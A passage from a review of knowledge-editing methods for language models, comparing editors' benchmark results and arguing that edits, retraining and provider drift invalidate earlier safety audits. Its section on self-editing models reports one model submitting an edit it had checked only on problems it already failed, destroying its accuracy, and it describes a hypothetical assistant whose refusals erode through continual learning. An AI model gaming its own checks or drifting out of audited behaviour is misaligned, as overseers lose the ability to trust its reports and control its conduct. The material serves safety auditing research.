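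UltraEdit needs no hypernetwork and uses the same least-squares formula as MALMEN to turn the normalised gradients into a weight change. Ma and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each change has a bounded expected size and changes for unrelated facts become nearly orthogonal. One assumption is that the gradient statistics drift less and less as editing continues, and their measurements on several models are consistent with it. The total change can still grow, so this guarantee is weaker than the fixed ceiling of the batch-equivalent rule. In the table of directions above, orthogonal changes of length 1 added up to a length of 100 after 10,000 edits.

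Earlier edits can help later ones because the running statistics become more accurate. When Ma and colleagues skipped the first half of a sequence, the edits in the second half worked less well. Their own editor, StableEdit, therefore begins with a few warm-up edits. Warming up on medical facts instead of facts from the target dataset changed the scores by only 0.43 points on average. StableEdit also uses full whitening, which removes correlations between the gradient's entries as well as differences in their scale.

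They wrote 20,000 zsRE facts into Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 100 at a time:

| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 36.8 | 35.8 | 38.9 |
| MEMIT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 86.1 | 81.2 | 26.3 |
| RLEdit | 91.1 | 89.6 | 41.4 |
| UltraEdit | 90.1 | 87.4 | 49.5 |
| StableEdit | 90.6 | 88.4 | 48.2 |

AlphaEdit did far better here than in the reproducibility study, but it scored 6.4% on the same model with facts from another dataset, FEVER, and zero on Mistral-7B with all four datasets. StableEdit's efficacy was still 72.4% after 500,000 edits from WikiBigEdit, a collection of real changes to the Wikidata database. Llama-3-8B-Instruct stayed close to its original scores on five language tasks through 30,000 edits with StableEdit. StableEdit takes a tenth of a second per fact, while AlphaEdit takes six seconds.

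When Ma and colleagues removed normalisation from StableEdit, Mistral-7B scored 39.1% for efficacy, 38.2% for generalisation and 41.6% for specificity on WikiBigEdit, almost exactly the scores of the unedited model. They call this a "dramatic collapse", but the figures suggest that the updates had become too small to have any effect. The experiment shows that StableEdit needs normalisation to write facts at all. The evidence that normalisation prevents damage has to come from the comparisons with other editors.

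### Keeping edits in a separate store

Another group of editors leaves the original weights alone and adds a store of edits, with a rule for deciding when to use it. The three best-known examples make that decision in different ways:

- **SERAC** keeps a list of edits. A classifier checks whether a prompt falls within the scope of one of them, and if so a second, smaller model answers.
- **GRACE** attaches a codebook to one layer. When a hidden state comes close enough to a stored key, the stored value replaces the layer's output.
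- **WISE** edits a copy of an MLP matrix and routes each prompt either to the copy or to the original.

Prompts outside the store run through the original model, so the weights cannot drift. The routing rule becomes the difficult part. If it is too narrow, a rephrased question gets the old answer, and if it is too broad, the edit spreads to other subjects. *HoReN* (2026), which introduces another such editor, points out that the rule must also distinguish between similar edits as they accumulate.

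Li, Xu and Xu (2026), in *ALOE*, put the routing inside the model. ALOE leaves the matrix $W$ of one MLP layer as it is and adds a second term:

$$F(h) = Wh + U\,g(h), \qquad g(h) = \phi\left(\alpha \odot (V^T\bar{h} - \tau)\right)$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the layer's input scaled to length 1. Each column of $V$ is the address of one edit, and the matching column of $U$ is the change to the output. The gate $\phi$ is exactly zero while the match between input and address is well below a threshold $\tau$, and it opens as the match improves, at a rate set by $\alpha$. Li, Xu and Xu train the addresses on rewordings of each request and on questions about the same subject whose answers should not change. An edit to someone's birthplace should then leave the answer about their employer unchanged. ROME cannot separate the two facts this way because its key is based on the subject.

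The tests covered sequences of 839 to 1,301 edits on three models with 7 to 8 billion weights and counted only exact matches. ALOE gave the new answer to 95.5% to 99.9% of the original requests and kept 98.1% to 100% of unrelated answers, but it answered only 22% to 47% of rephrased requests correctly. On one model, the gate opened to an average of 0.86 for the original wording and 0.06 for a rewording. GRACE did even worse on rephrased requests, answering at most 9% correctly. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with CounterFact, AlphaEdit answered 81% of rephrased requests correctly but kept only 33% of unrelated answers.

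A separate store therefore prevents cumulative damage to the weights largely by applying the edit less often. Its storage and computation also grow with the number of edits. It may be the safest choice for correcting a few hundred answers to known questions, but it is a poor way to teach a model a fact that users will ask about in many wordings.

### How the newer methods compare

No single experiment compares all of these methods, and the conditions differ too much for a ranking. The best reported results are as follows:

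| Method and model | Edits | New answers given | General ability | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit, Llama-3-8B | 2,000, in batches of 100 | 99.3% (CounterFact) | Largely stable to 3,000 edits; MMLU near 0.1 at 10,000 | New answer beats the old one |
| Batch-equivalent MEMIT, Qwen3-8B | 10,000, one at a time | 91.3% (CounterFact) | MMLU 70.5%, from 72.5% at 1,000 edits | New answer is the most probable |
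| StableEdit, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 20,000, in batches of 100 | 90.6% (zsRE) | Five language tasks near original scores to 30,000 edits | Standard efficacy score |
| ALOE, three models | 839 to 1,301, fitted together | 95.5–99.9% (three datasets) | Not tested; 98.1–100% of unrelated answers kept | Exact match |

The number of facts matters less than the number of separate updates. AlphaEdit withstood 2,000 edits when Suresh and Hariharan applied them in 20 batches, but it failed after about 2,000 when Liu and colleagues applied them one at a time. Wang and colleagues, who developed HiEdit, argue that applying edits one at a time is the more realistic test because corrections arrive that way. They also found that other editors with high specificity on CounterFact achieved it largely because they failed to write the new facts.

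Edited models degrade after far fewer edits when several edits concern the same subject. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) tested sequences from S2RKE, the benchmark with several facts per subject, and measured whether models could use the edits while following instructions. Its own editor, RoSE, scored 67.3% overall on Llama-3.1-8B after 20 edits and 59.2% after 40. Results from 10,000 edits, each to a different subject, are therefore a poor guide to how well a model will perform after 40 updates about a few politicians.

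Pohl and colleagues showed that rankings depend on batch size as well as on scoring. On questions about the consequences of an edit, scored by searching the generated text, unedited GPT-J outscored a version with 16 MEMIT edits, 54.3% to 47.5%.

### Which claims of harmless editing hold up?

The best-supported claim is that thousands of edits need not destroy a model. Two independent approaches, batch-equivalent updates and normalised gradients, kept general test scores roughly level for 10,000 and 30,000 edits respectively. Most editors in 2024 managed only a few dozen. But AlphaEdit still affected existing knowledge, as measured by CounterFact's neighbouring prompts, well before any collapse.

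Models may also learn little from such long sequences of edits. In the test by Gu, Huang and colleagues, 1,000 UltraEdit edits changed what the model wrote but barely changed which answer it chose from a list. StableEdit, a refinement of UltraEdit, scores highly after 20,000 edits but may share this weakness. Another reason for doubt is that zsRE words its facts as questions. Gupta and colleagues took facts they had successfully edited as questions and prompted the model with the start of a statement, such as "The architect of Villa Kampen is". The model failed to complete about 70% of these statements correctly. They used older models without instruction tuning, so the figure may be lower for current ones.

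The general-ability tests can miss moderate damage. Liu and colleagues' language-task scores for Qwen3-8B are all multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests about 200 questions per task. A real loss of three or four points would then be only six or eight questions, which would be hard to tell from chance. Multiple-choice and classification tasks also require only a word or a letter, so a model could keep its score while its longer answers got worse.

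Refusals have been tested least. Suresh and Hariharan's XSTest results cover only AlphaEdit on four models, three of which scored low before editing. For batch-equivalent MEMIT and StableEdit, the published tests of general ability measure language understanding and knowledge. An operator who used either method for 10,000 updates would have good reason to expect a working model, but no measurement of whether it still refused the same requests.

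## Are released models really edited, and how often do they change?

Providers change released models in several ways, but there is little reason to think they use ROME, MEMIT or MEND to do it. The main experiments with these methods used research copies of models, and none documents a company using the methods on a model it serves to customers. Meng and colleagues did not recommend ROME for editing such models. A provider could edit a model without announcing it, so published research cannot show how common the practice is.

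### Five kinds of change

| Change | What is different afterwards | Do the weights change? |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted weight edit | A few matrices, changed for a chosen fact or behaviour | Yes |
| Further fine-tuning | Any or all of the weights, or an added adapter | Yes |
| Replaced snapshot | The whole model, sometimes under the same product name | Yes |
| New system prompt or filter | The operator's standing instructions, or the software that screens requests and answers | No |
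| Learning during use | Usually a store of notes or documents, in some experiments the weights | Sometimes |

Every change in the table creates a new version, even if the weights stay the same. A provider whose model still names Keir Starmer as prime minister could edit that fact, but it could also put the new name in the system prompt or let the model search the web. Waiting for the next snapshot is another option, since providers regularly retire old models and replace them.

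### How fast facts change

Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, estimated how many updates a model would need and compared editing with the alternatives. Their dataset, WikiBigEdit, comes from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples. An automated process builds it in five steps:

1. It compares two snapshots of Wikidata from different dates and separates new or changed triples from unchanged ones.
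2. It discards unsuitable triples, such as those with names of more than five words or with several correct objects for the same subject and relation.
3. It pairs each changed fact with a similar fact whose answer should stay the same, to test specificity.
4. It looks for changed facts that form a chain. The podcast is named after the iPod, and Apple makes the iPod, so a question can ask about the podcast and expect "Apple". About 3.9% of the changed facts combine in this way.
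5. Language models turn the triples into questions, reword them, and rewrite them in the voice of a character such as a detective or a pirate.

The first edition covers February to June 2024. Adding up its eight intervals by month gives the following totals:

| Month | New or changed facts |
|---|---|
| February | 59,691 |
| March | 98,356 |
| April | 121,754 |
| May | 101,550 |
| June | 124,684 |
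| Total | 506,035 |

This is about 3,350 facts a day, but many of them don't concern recent events. Wikidata also changes when someone records an old fact. For example, one question asks for the doctoral advisor of Omar Khayyám, who died in the twelfth century. The five models that Thede and colleagues tested, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, failed about 82% of the questions on average. They did worst on obscure and recent facts. A provider that cared mainly about well-known facts would need far fewer updates.

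The obstacle for a provider trying to keep up in 2025 was the damage that accumulates over a long sequence of edits, not computing time. At the speed Meng and colleagues measured for MEMIT on GPT-J, 3,350 edits take about two and a half hours on one graphics processor.

### Editing, fine-tuning and retrieval compared

Thede and colleagues ran ROME, r-ROME, MEMIT and WISE on WikiBigEdit alongside two simpler approaches, continued fine-tuning and retrieval. The fine-tuning used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small pair of matrices alongside each selected weight matrix. They tried it with and without merging the adapter's new weights with its earlier ones after each interval. For retrieval, they stored every question with its answer and gave the model the two stored entries closest to each new question.

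| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| ROME, r-ROME, MEMIT | Collapsed within a few hundred updates |
| WISE | Fell back to the unedited model's accuracy within 10,000 updates |
| LoRA | Worked well for about 100,000 updates, then fell to the original accuracy or below |
| LoRA with merging | Learned less at first, but overtook plain LoRA after about 100,000 updates |
| Retrieval | Nearly perfect on stored questions, 78.6% on rewordings, 66.2% on questions in a character's voice |

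Retrieval's near-perfect score means little because the test used the same questions that were in the store. The scores on reworded questions are better evidence, and retrieval still beat every editor on them. It was weak on chained questions, where it found both necessary facts only 10% of the time and accuracy stayed close to the original level. Retrieval also slowed answering, though it had at most doubled the time by the end of the half-million updates.

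The editing result is partly out of date, since StableEdit later retained most of 500,000 edits from this dataset. Thede and colleagues also applied MEMIT in sequence, and it performs much worse that way than in a single large batch.

Even with better editing methods, providers have reasons to prefer the alternatives. An operator can inspect, correct or delete a retrieved document. Fine-tuning uses tools that developers already have, and can change a model's skills and manner as well as its facts. A new snapshot updates everything at once. Editing is most attractive where an operator cannot accept longer prompts or slower answers, or needs the correction to work without a database connection.

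Kim's *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write* offers a compromise for a small experimental model. Each new fact is stored as a record outside the weights, which takes 12 milliseconds to add. The record takes effect only if the subject's exact name appears in the last 64 tokens and the hidden state closely matches a stored key. It then raises the stored answer's score above that of every other token. After 10,000 WikiBigEdit facts were added, the model correctly answered 99.9% of the edited questions and 97.4% of the rewordings, and 98.2% of its unrelated answers had not changed. The weakness is that a question with a nickname or misspelling would get the old answer.

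In the same test, the model recalled at most 36.3% of the facts after fine-tuning or LoRA, and it became much worse at predicting text. LoRA had done much better for Thede and colleagues, so how well it works as an alternative to editing depends heavily on the model and the training settings.

### Weight-space programming

Interest in direct weight edits also rose in November 2026 because of *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, an open model with about 800 million weights, better at mathematics without any training. Astra could run code on the weights and test the small model on practice problems.

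Qwen3.5-0.8B often repeats itself until it reaches its token limit. According to a review by Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, Astra traced the repetition to one direction in the output of two MLP layers. It then subtracted that direction from 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model. Franzen (2026), in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*, gives the results:

| Measure | Original | Edited |
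|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that hit the token limit | 93.0% | 33.1% |

TabbyML's *Weight-Space Playground*, an online demonstration, shows that the changed weights are in layers 15 and 19, in the second MLP matrix, which is also the matrix that ROME edits. The arithmetic is similar too. Let $u$ be the direction of the repetition, and let $c$ list how much of it the edit subtracts from each neuron's output weights. For a key $k$, the outputs after the two kinds of edit are

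$$\text{Astra: } Wk - (c^Tk)\,u, \qquad \text{ROME: } Wk + \left((C^{-1}k_*)^Tk\right)\Lambda$$

Both edits push the output along a fixed vector, and the key determines how far. ROME calibrates the push to the key of one subject, such as the Space Needle. In Astra's edit, the push depends on a small group of neurons that can be active in text on any subject. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (ZhiW, 2026) identifies Astra's edit as a form of activation steering, an established technique that shifts a model's hidden states along a chosen direction.

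Maier points out that the edit removes an obstacle to abilities the model already had, rather than adding knowledge. A control experiment supports this, because Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, improved only from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

Side effects are harder to define for an edit against repetition than for an edit to a single fact. If an edit changes the Space Needle's location, nearly every other answer should stay the same, so an evaluator can count the ones that changed. An edit against repetition is supposed to change answers on every subject, so someone has to decide which other behaviours to protect. Results on GSM8K and IFEval show that the benefit extended beyond the original test, but neither benchmark measures whether the model still refuses dangerous requests.

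The size of the gain is also uncertain. Takehi and colleagues ran Astra once for each budget of trial runs. The model edited using 50 trial runs scored 48.1% on MATH-500, but the one edited using 25 scored only 14.1%. On IFEval, the model edited using 25 runs scored 39.9%, below the 49.0% scored by the one edited using 10.

### Are direct edits becoming cheaper?

The best attempt took 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours lost to a service outage. Franzen notes that Takehi and colleagues have not established any savings over ordinary training, and describes AI-assisted weight repair as a potential workflow, not an established commercial capability. Goedecke (2026) argues in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that a competent researcher would have made the same edit in the same way, and that normal training remains the best way to update a model. The San Diego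 group's results lend this some support, because the group improved on Astra's edit by training the vector that controls the edit's strength.

These objections concern whether Astra's edit was new or better than training, not whether a researcher can now delegate the search for an edit to a language model. Such delegation lowers the expertise required. *Program-as-Weights* (Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that less expertise is needed, since its method turns a plain-language description of a small task, such as repairing malformed data, into a compact neural component that runs on the user's own machine.

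Edited weights also spread easily. The modified Qwen model can be downloaded as RikiyaT's *Qwen3.5-0.8B-weight-space-programming*, and an engineer at Hugging Face, the site that hosts it, rebuilt it from the published logs. This research release puts an edited model into public use, but it isn't evidence of what commercial providers do. People can also edit weights maliciously.

### Models that edit themselves

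In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5-27B edit itself. They gave the model access to its weights, its graded answers to practice maths problems, and up to 20 trial runs per session. The software blocked gradients and optimisers, so the model had to choose each change by reasoning and testing. Before the model could submit an edit, the software tested it on 256 reserved problems, and the model then decided whether to submit it.

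In five of eight sessions, the model withdrew without submitting anything. Fan and colleagues tested the edits from the other three on 490 unseen problems, with eight answers to each. The unedited model scored 57.2%.

| Session | Edit | Accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raised a bias term in 7 linear-attention layers by 3.0 | 57.8% | 0.5, within chance |
| 2 | Subtracted five times the component along one direction in layer 63, which reversed and enlarged it | 61.3% | 4.0 |
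| 8 | Raised the same bias term in all 48 such layers by 0.5 | 63.8% | 6.6 |

As with the smaller Qwen model, the largest gain coincided with a drop in answers that ran out of tokens. Fan and colleagues stress that accuracy rose and never fell over the eight sessions. But every session restarted from the original weights, so later edits did not build on earlier ones. Three unrelated results would be in rising order by chance one time in six.

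Among the smaller models in the same family, the 2B model made no edit. The 4B model's changes broke it in testing, and it then withdrew them. The 9B model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. It had tested the edit only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests could not show a loss of accuracy.

Fan and colleagues tested the 27B model's edits on mathematics. They also ran six image benchmarks, but for a separate experiment in which the model repaired a deliberately damaged copy of itself. The repair raised the copy's average image score from 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with 84.3% for the undamaged model. This shows that a repair found on text can restore other abilities, but it is not evidence about the side effects of the edits that improved mathematics. Fan and colleagues recommend evaluating every self-edited model for safety and confirming it before use. If a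 deployed model edited itself between tasks, as they envisage, its operator could have a new version to evaluate after every session.

### Correcting invented software packages

Specialised corrections are another plausible use of model editing. Models that write code sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist, and attackers can register malicious software under those names. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents an editor called BOUND for this problem.

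ROME and MEMIT fit the task poorly. A request for packages that handle weather data has no single subject whose key an editor could change, and no single correct answer. One reply can also mix real and invented names. BOUND therefore looks for the attention and MLP matrices that most affect the model's preference for invented names over real ones. It adds small LoRA adapters to those matrices and trains them to keep the model recommending the real packages, make the invented names less likely, and leave the probabilities on a set of related prompts unchanged.

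Across three open models, BOUND reduced the share of invented packages by 79.9% on the prompts used for editing and by 65.4% on new prompts. The reduction was smaller in other tasks, at 34.0% for installation commands and 12.8% for code generation. Several of the methods that Liu and colleagues compared with BOUND also reduced invented names, but partly by making the model recommend fewer packages of any kind. A test that counted only invented names would have overstated how much these methods improved the model.

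BOUND's adapters average 731 kilobytes, about 20,000 times smaller than a fully fine-tuned copy of the model. An operator could distribute such a correction as easily as a small software update. BOUND protects against side effects only on the original requests and prompts about real packages, so the operator would still have to test the model's other uses.

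## Why does an edit undermine an earlier audit?

An audit result describes one version of a model. After an edit replaces that version, the result applies to the model in use only if someone can show that the edit didn't change what the audit tested. The same applies when a provider retrains, replaces or reconfigures a model. The most direct measurements of how audit results go out of date come from those broader changes, not from weight edits.

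### The argument step by step

Suppose an auditor finds that a model refuses every request in a large set of dangerous prompts. The operator then edits the model to give the new prime minister's name. The argument for testing refusals again runs as follows:

1. The audit describes the version that the auditor tested.
2. The edit creates another version.
3. The old result applies to the new version only if there is evidence that the edit left refusals unchanged.
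4. The small size of the edit is not such evidence, and neither is a good specificity score.

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, split a safety claim into two assertions. The first is that some configuration of a system had a certain property when someone tested it. The second is that people who use the system today reach that same configuration. An edit makes the second assertion false, even if the first remains true. This holds even if the edited model refuses exactly as before, which nobody knows until someone checks.

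The size of a weight change is a poor predictor of its effects, as the experiments with KnowledgeEditor and GPT-6 Astra showed. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, found a similar mismatch in compressed models, which store each weight as a 4-bit code. They recomputed the codes five times, each after a period of learning. Accuracy on four standard tests fell by 0.8 points on average, and changing 1.2% of the codes reduced accuracy as much as changing 34.6%.

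Specificity tests do not cover refusals, and they can miss changes even in ordinary text, as the ten ROME edits to Llama 3 8B showed.

Even a test of the right property can mislead if the auditor looks only at the average. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) examined 32 comparisons in which other researchers had added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. The median change in the overall score was 0.68 percentage points, but the median change per question was 6.78 points, because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. The experiment did not change the models' weights, but changes can cancel in the same way after an edit. An edited model could keep its average refusal rate while starting to comply with requests it used to refuse.

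One way to carry a result over is to prove that it holds for a whole region of weights. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, look for a region $T$ around the tested weights in which

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\phi(\theta', x, y)\right] \leq \delta \quad \text{for every } \theta' \text{ in } T$$

Here $\phi$ measures how badly the model with weights $\theta'$ does on an input $x$ with correct answer $y$, and $\delta$ is the highest average of $\phi$ that the auditor will accept. The region is a box that gives each weight a lower and an upper limit. If an update takes the weights outside the box, the method moves them to the nearest point inside, and the guarantee then holds regardless of the update's purpose.

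The experiments used image and text classifiers. In deep networks, the calculation overestimates the possible damage, especially from changes to early layers, so it may allow almost no change to those layers. The method is hard to combine with ROME and MEMIT because they edit early or middle layers. For a large language model, the practical alternative is to compare the two versions on a sample of prompts.

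### An illustrative calculation

If a model fails on a share $p$ of all prompts, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ randomly chosen prompts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

An auditor who sees no failures in $n$ prompts can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about $3/n$, which is 0.1% for 3,000 prompts.

The operator then edits the model and runs both versions on 1,000 prompts. If every answer is the same, the share of prompts on which the versions differ is at most about 0.3%. The edited model can fail on a prompt only if the audited version also failed there or the answer has changed. Its failure rate is therefore at most

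$$0.1\% + 0.3\% = 0.4\%$$

If the operator makes ten edits and compares each new version only with the one before, the 0.3% allowances from each comparison add up. Comparing the tenth version directly with the audited one avoids this.

| Check | Comparisons | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Original audit, 3,000 prompts | 0 | 0.1% |
| One edit, compared with the audited version | 1,000 | 0.4% |
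| Ten edits, each compared with the version before | 10,000 | 3.1% |
| Ten edits, only the tenth version compared with the audited one | 1,000 | 0.4% |

The chain of comparisons takes ten times as much work as the direct comparison and gives a bound almost eight times as high. The 3.1% is the highest failure rate that the checks do not rule out, not an estimate of how often the model fails. The operator can make the direct comparison only if they have kept a copy of the audited version.

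The calculation rests on three assumptions:

- All the prompts are random draws from the same population, and nobody used them to develop the edit.
- Decoding is fixed, so a version always gives the same answer to the same prompt.
- The 95% confidence applies to each bound separately. For 95% confidence in the combined result, the 0.4% becomes about 0.5% and the 3.1% becomes about 5.6%.

The bounds also describe ordinary sampling, not an attacker who searches for the one prompt in several thousand that works.

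The auditor will probably find some changed answers, because the most likely next token often changed after 2,000 MEMIT edits. The auditor would then have to judge whether each changed answer was a failure. This is still less work than judging every answer again, because a computer can pick out the identical ones. If judging takes little effort, the auditor can instead repeat the 3,000-prompt audit on the edited model, and finding no failures would restore the bound of 0.1%.

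### An investment audit repeated after a year

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested how long a real audit result lasts. Language models from five providers received a startup pitch with a founder's profile, then decided whether to invest and how much. The profiles differed only in the founder's name, which signalled gender and origin, and in the university the founder had attended. Half of the founders had attended Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, and the other half had attended less prestigious universities in the same countries. Each model evaluated each of the 216 profiles 25 times per pitch.

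Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, in September 2026 and again five weeks later, making 248,400 calls over 13 months. Four models took part in the first audit:

| Model | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Mistral's mistral-large-2411 | Retired on 31 May 2026 |
| Google's gemini-2.0-flash | Shut down on 1 June 2026 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Withdrawn on 14 May 2026 from the hosting service used for the audit |
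| OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | Still available under the same name, with shutdown set for 14 January 2027 |

The OpenAI model is a dated snapshot, a release that is supposed to stay fixed. In 2025 it gave founders from elite universities €16,950 more on average than other founders. A year later the gap was €12,966, and the preference had fallen from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. Five weeks after that it was 0.38, a much smaller change. Founders with French names had an advantage of 0.30 standard deviations in 2025, which had disappeared a year later.

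The evidence is stronger for the overall pattern than for any single effect. A joint test of all nine effects in the audit found a significant difference between the two years ($p = 0.005$). The fall in the preference for elite universities was significant when Facchini treated every call as a separate observation, but not in the stricter analysis, which grouped the calls by the 36 founder names and corrected for testing nine effects.

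The prompts were identical in both years, so their wording cannot be the cause. But the 2025 records do not show which model answered, so it is impossible to tell from the study what OpenAI changed. Facchini also repeated each 2026 run only once, which is not enough to establish how much a model's results normally vary. Anthropic's claude-fable-5-1, for example, went from 0.71 to 0.88 within five weeks.

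### Version drift and product drift

Facchini distinguishes two ways an audit result can go out of date. In version drift, the provider keeps the same model but changes how it serves it, for instance with new safety filters, default settings or infrastructure. Anthropic documented an example in July 2026, when it redeployed its Fable 5 model with a new safety filter and unchanged weights. In product drift, the provider replaces or removes the model behind a name. Since 8 October 2026, Google has answered requests for gemini-3.7-flash with gemini-3.8-flash.

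Both kinds of drift create a new version. The study concerns provider changes in general and contains no evidence that anyone edited a model's weights. But if a provider edited a few facts and kept the model's name, its customers would have the same problem, because their audit would cover a version they no longer used.

DeepSeek's newer model shows how an old audit can lead auditors to focus on the wrong measure. Among the founders it funded, the gap in funding between those from elite universities and those from other universities shrank from €30,435 to €9,403. A follow-up audit that measured only these amounts would have found a large improvement. But the gap in the share of founders who received any money had grown from 7 to 33 percentage points. The two models were tested a year apart, so these differences may also reflect other changes during that year.

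Customers may get little warning of such changes. Providers' stated notice periods for retiring generally available models range from none to six months, and none of the contracts Facchini examined guarantees a stable model. In the two cases where the study could compare stated and actual notice, OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months, although their policies promised six.

### Benchmark scores carried across releases

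Organisations also reuse scores when a developer releases a new generation of a model under the same family name. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this practice on three successive generations of each of four open model families (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). They gave all twelve models the same 200 questions from each of five benchmarks for truthfulness, bias and safety, in three wordings.

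From one generation to the next, scores changed by 8.00 percentage points on average, in either direction. If the models' true accuracy had stayed the same, chance alone would have produced an average change of about 2.22 points. Scores fell in 19 of the 40 comparisons, so a newer model was almost as likely to do worse as better. A few examples show the range:

| Family and benchmark | First generation | Second | Third |
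|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 50.8% | 51.2% | 50.0% |
| Qwen, TruthfulQA | 42.5% | 51.3% | 24.7% |
| Gemma, BBQ (social bias) | 31.7% | 30.3% | 65.0% |
| Yi, XSTest (which requests to refuse) | 51.6% | 65.2% | 74.7% |
| Qwen, XSTest | 74.2% | 65.5% | 63.7% |

Mistral's old truthfulness score would still have been fairly accurate, but nobody could have known that without running the test again. The scores in the two XSTest rows move in opposite directions, so an auditor could not apply a standard correction to an old score.

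The study covers only models with up to 12 billion weights, and four of its five benchmarks were modified versions. The 2.22 points are a reference value, not a formal significance test. The 8 points do not estimate the effect of an edit, because new generations differ from each other far more than a model differs from its edited copy, and some are larger than their predecessors. They do show that a shared family name does not justify reusing one model's score for another.

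### Reasons not to repeat every audit

Some audit findings also hold for later models. The preference for elite universities appeared in all 16 of Facchini's runs with the original pitch, across five providers, and in 33 of 36 combinations of six models and six pitches. Facchini suggests that it persists because providers train their models on similar data. Someone who had read only the 2025 audit would have correctly expected the preference in the newer models, but would have been wrong about its size and form. The audit therefore still justifies a warning that models of this kind favour elite founders, but not a certificate that the gap is below some limit.

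Fixed snapshots remove much of the problem. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, describe how DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat for 19 months while moving it through ten documented releases. A customer using a fixed snapshot would have avoided those changes. An organisation that runs an open model on its own computers has even more control, since the model changes only when the organisation changes it.

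The dated name of a hosted model snapshot probably does not identify one unchanging system. Ristea and Mavroudis sent the same prompt to six OpenAI model names for two months in 2026 and recorded the code that OpenAI attached to each answer to identify the system configuration. The snapshot in Facchini's study, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, returned 163 different codes, and the most common one accounted for only 8.4% of the answers. OpenAI does not publish exactly what the codes mean, and a new code need not mean different behaviour.

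Outsiders also have to trust the provider about which model it is serving. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine providers. Seven published safety measurements, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model they accessed was the one in the safety report.

The most practical objection is the work involved. A full audit may need experts to judge thousands of answers, and an operator that corrects facts every week cannot repeat that each time. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues acknowledge that complete re-testing is often impractical. Most repetitions might also find nothing. Liu and colleagues measured five accuracy losses, none of which was distinguishable from chance on its own. The loss became clear only when they combined all five. An operator that tested after each change and judged each result separately could have found nothing wrong all five times.

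Reynolds offers a reasonable middle position, in which an update reopens only the parts of an argument it affects. An auditor can therefore keep the task definitions, the scoring rules and the evidence about unchanged parts of the system. How much to test again should depend on the stakes, how much is known about the change, and how broad the original claim was. If an edit corrects the name of a prime minister in a homework assistant, the automatic comparison with the audited version might be enough. The same edit to a model that an audit had cleared for handling dangerous biological questions would justify repeating the refusal tests, because even a rare failure could be serious. This position answers the objection about cost, but it does not make the old result valid by default.

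### When a model never stops changing

The argument so far depends on having separate versions to compare. This is less realistic with continual learning, in which a model's weights keep changing while people use it. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes an imaginary programming assistant called CodeBot. CodeBot refuses to write malware before release, but its weights then change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Many users who object to a refusal have a legitimate purpose, such as testing their own company's security, so CodeBot gradually learns that complying is usually helpful. After six months it may refuse much less often, although nobody attacked it or decided to change it.

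The example is hypothetical, and according to the article, continual learning on this scale had not yet reached the leading models as of January 2026. In small experiments, however, *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026) found that updating models with new facts from a stream of claims lowered their retention by 3 to 4 points on facts that should have stayed the same.

Checking each update against the one before would fail here because the bounds add up, as in the earlier calculation. If every comparison leaves room for another 0.3%, the combined bound reaches 100% after about 333 updates and rules out nothing. A busy assistant could make that many updates in a day. The operator would instead have to save copies of the model at intervals and compare each with the audited version. Even then, the result would apply to the saved copy, and users would already be talking to a later one.

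An audit can become outdated even if the weights stay fixed. *Context Scaling* (2026) points out that stored memories and documents can also change a system's behaviour after it has passed a safety evaluation. A false or malicious note in an assistant's memory can affect many later conversations, but an operator can find and delete harmful notes, as with retrieved documents.

*Position* (2026), a paper on systems trained by reinforcement learning, argues that a fixed system gets worse as the world around it changes, and that adapting is part of staying safe. A language model that still names Keir Starmer as prime minister is a mild example. The argument is a good reason to allow updates, but it does not show that an audit's findings still hold after a particular update.

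Liu and colleagues propose a way to keep a fixed reference point while a model learns. A compressed model rounds each weight to one of a few stored values, so many slightly different weights share the same stored value. If every weight between 0.45 and 0.55 is stored as 0.50, their method can move the weight in use to 0.53, and rounding it again still gives exactly 0.50. The method keeps the new knowledge in a separate file, and removing that file restores the released model.

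In tests, the method wrote 83 to 99% of a collection of real facts into several published models. An auditor could always recover the tested version and compare it with the one in use. Because the updated model's predictions on unrelated text change as it learns, Liu and colleagues do not claim that the original test results apply to it.

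## How can an auditor tell that a model was edited, and what changed?

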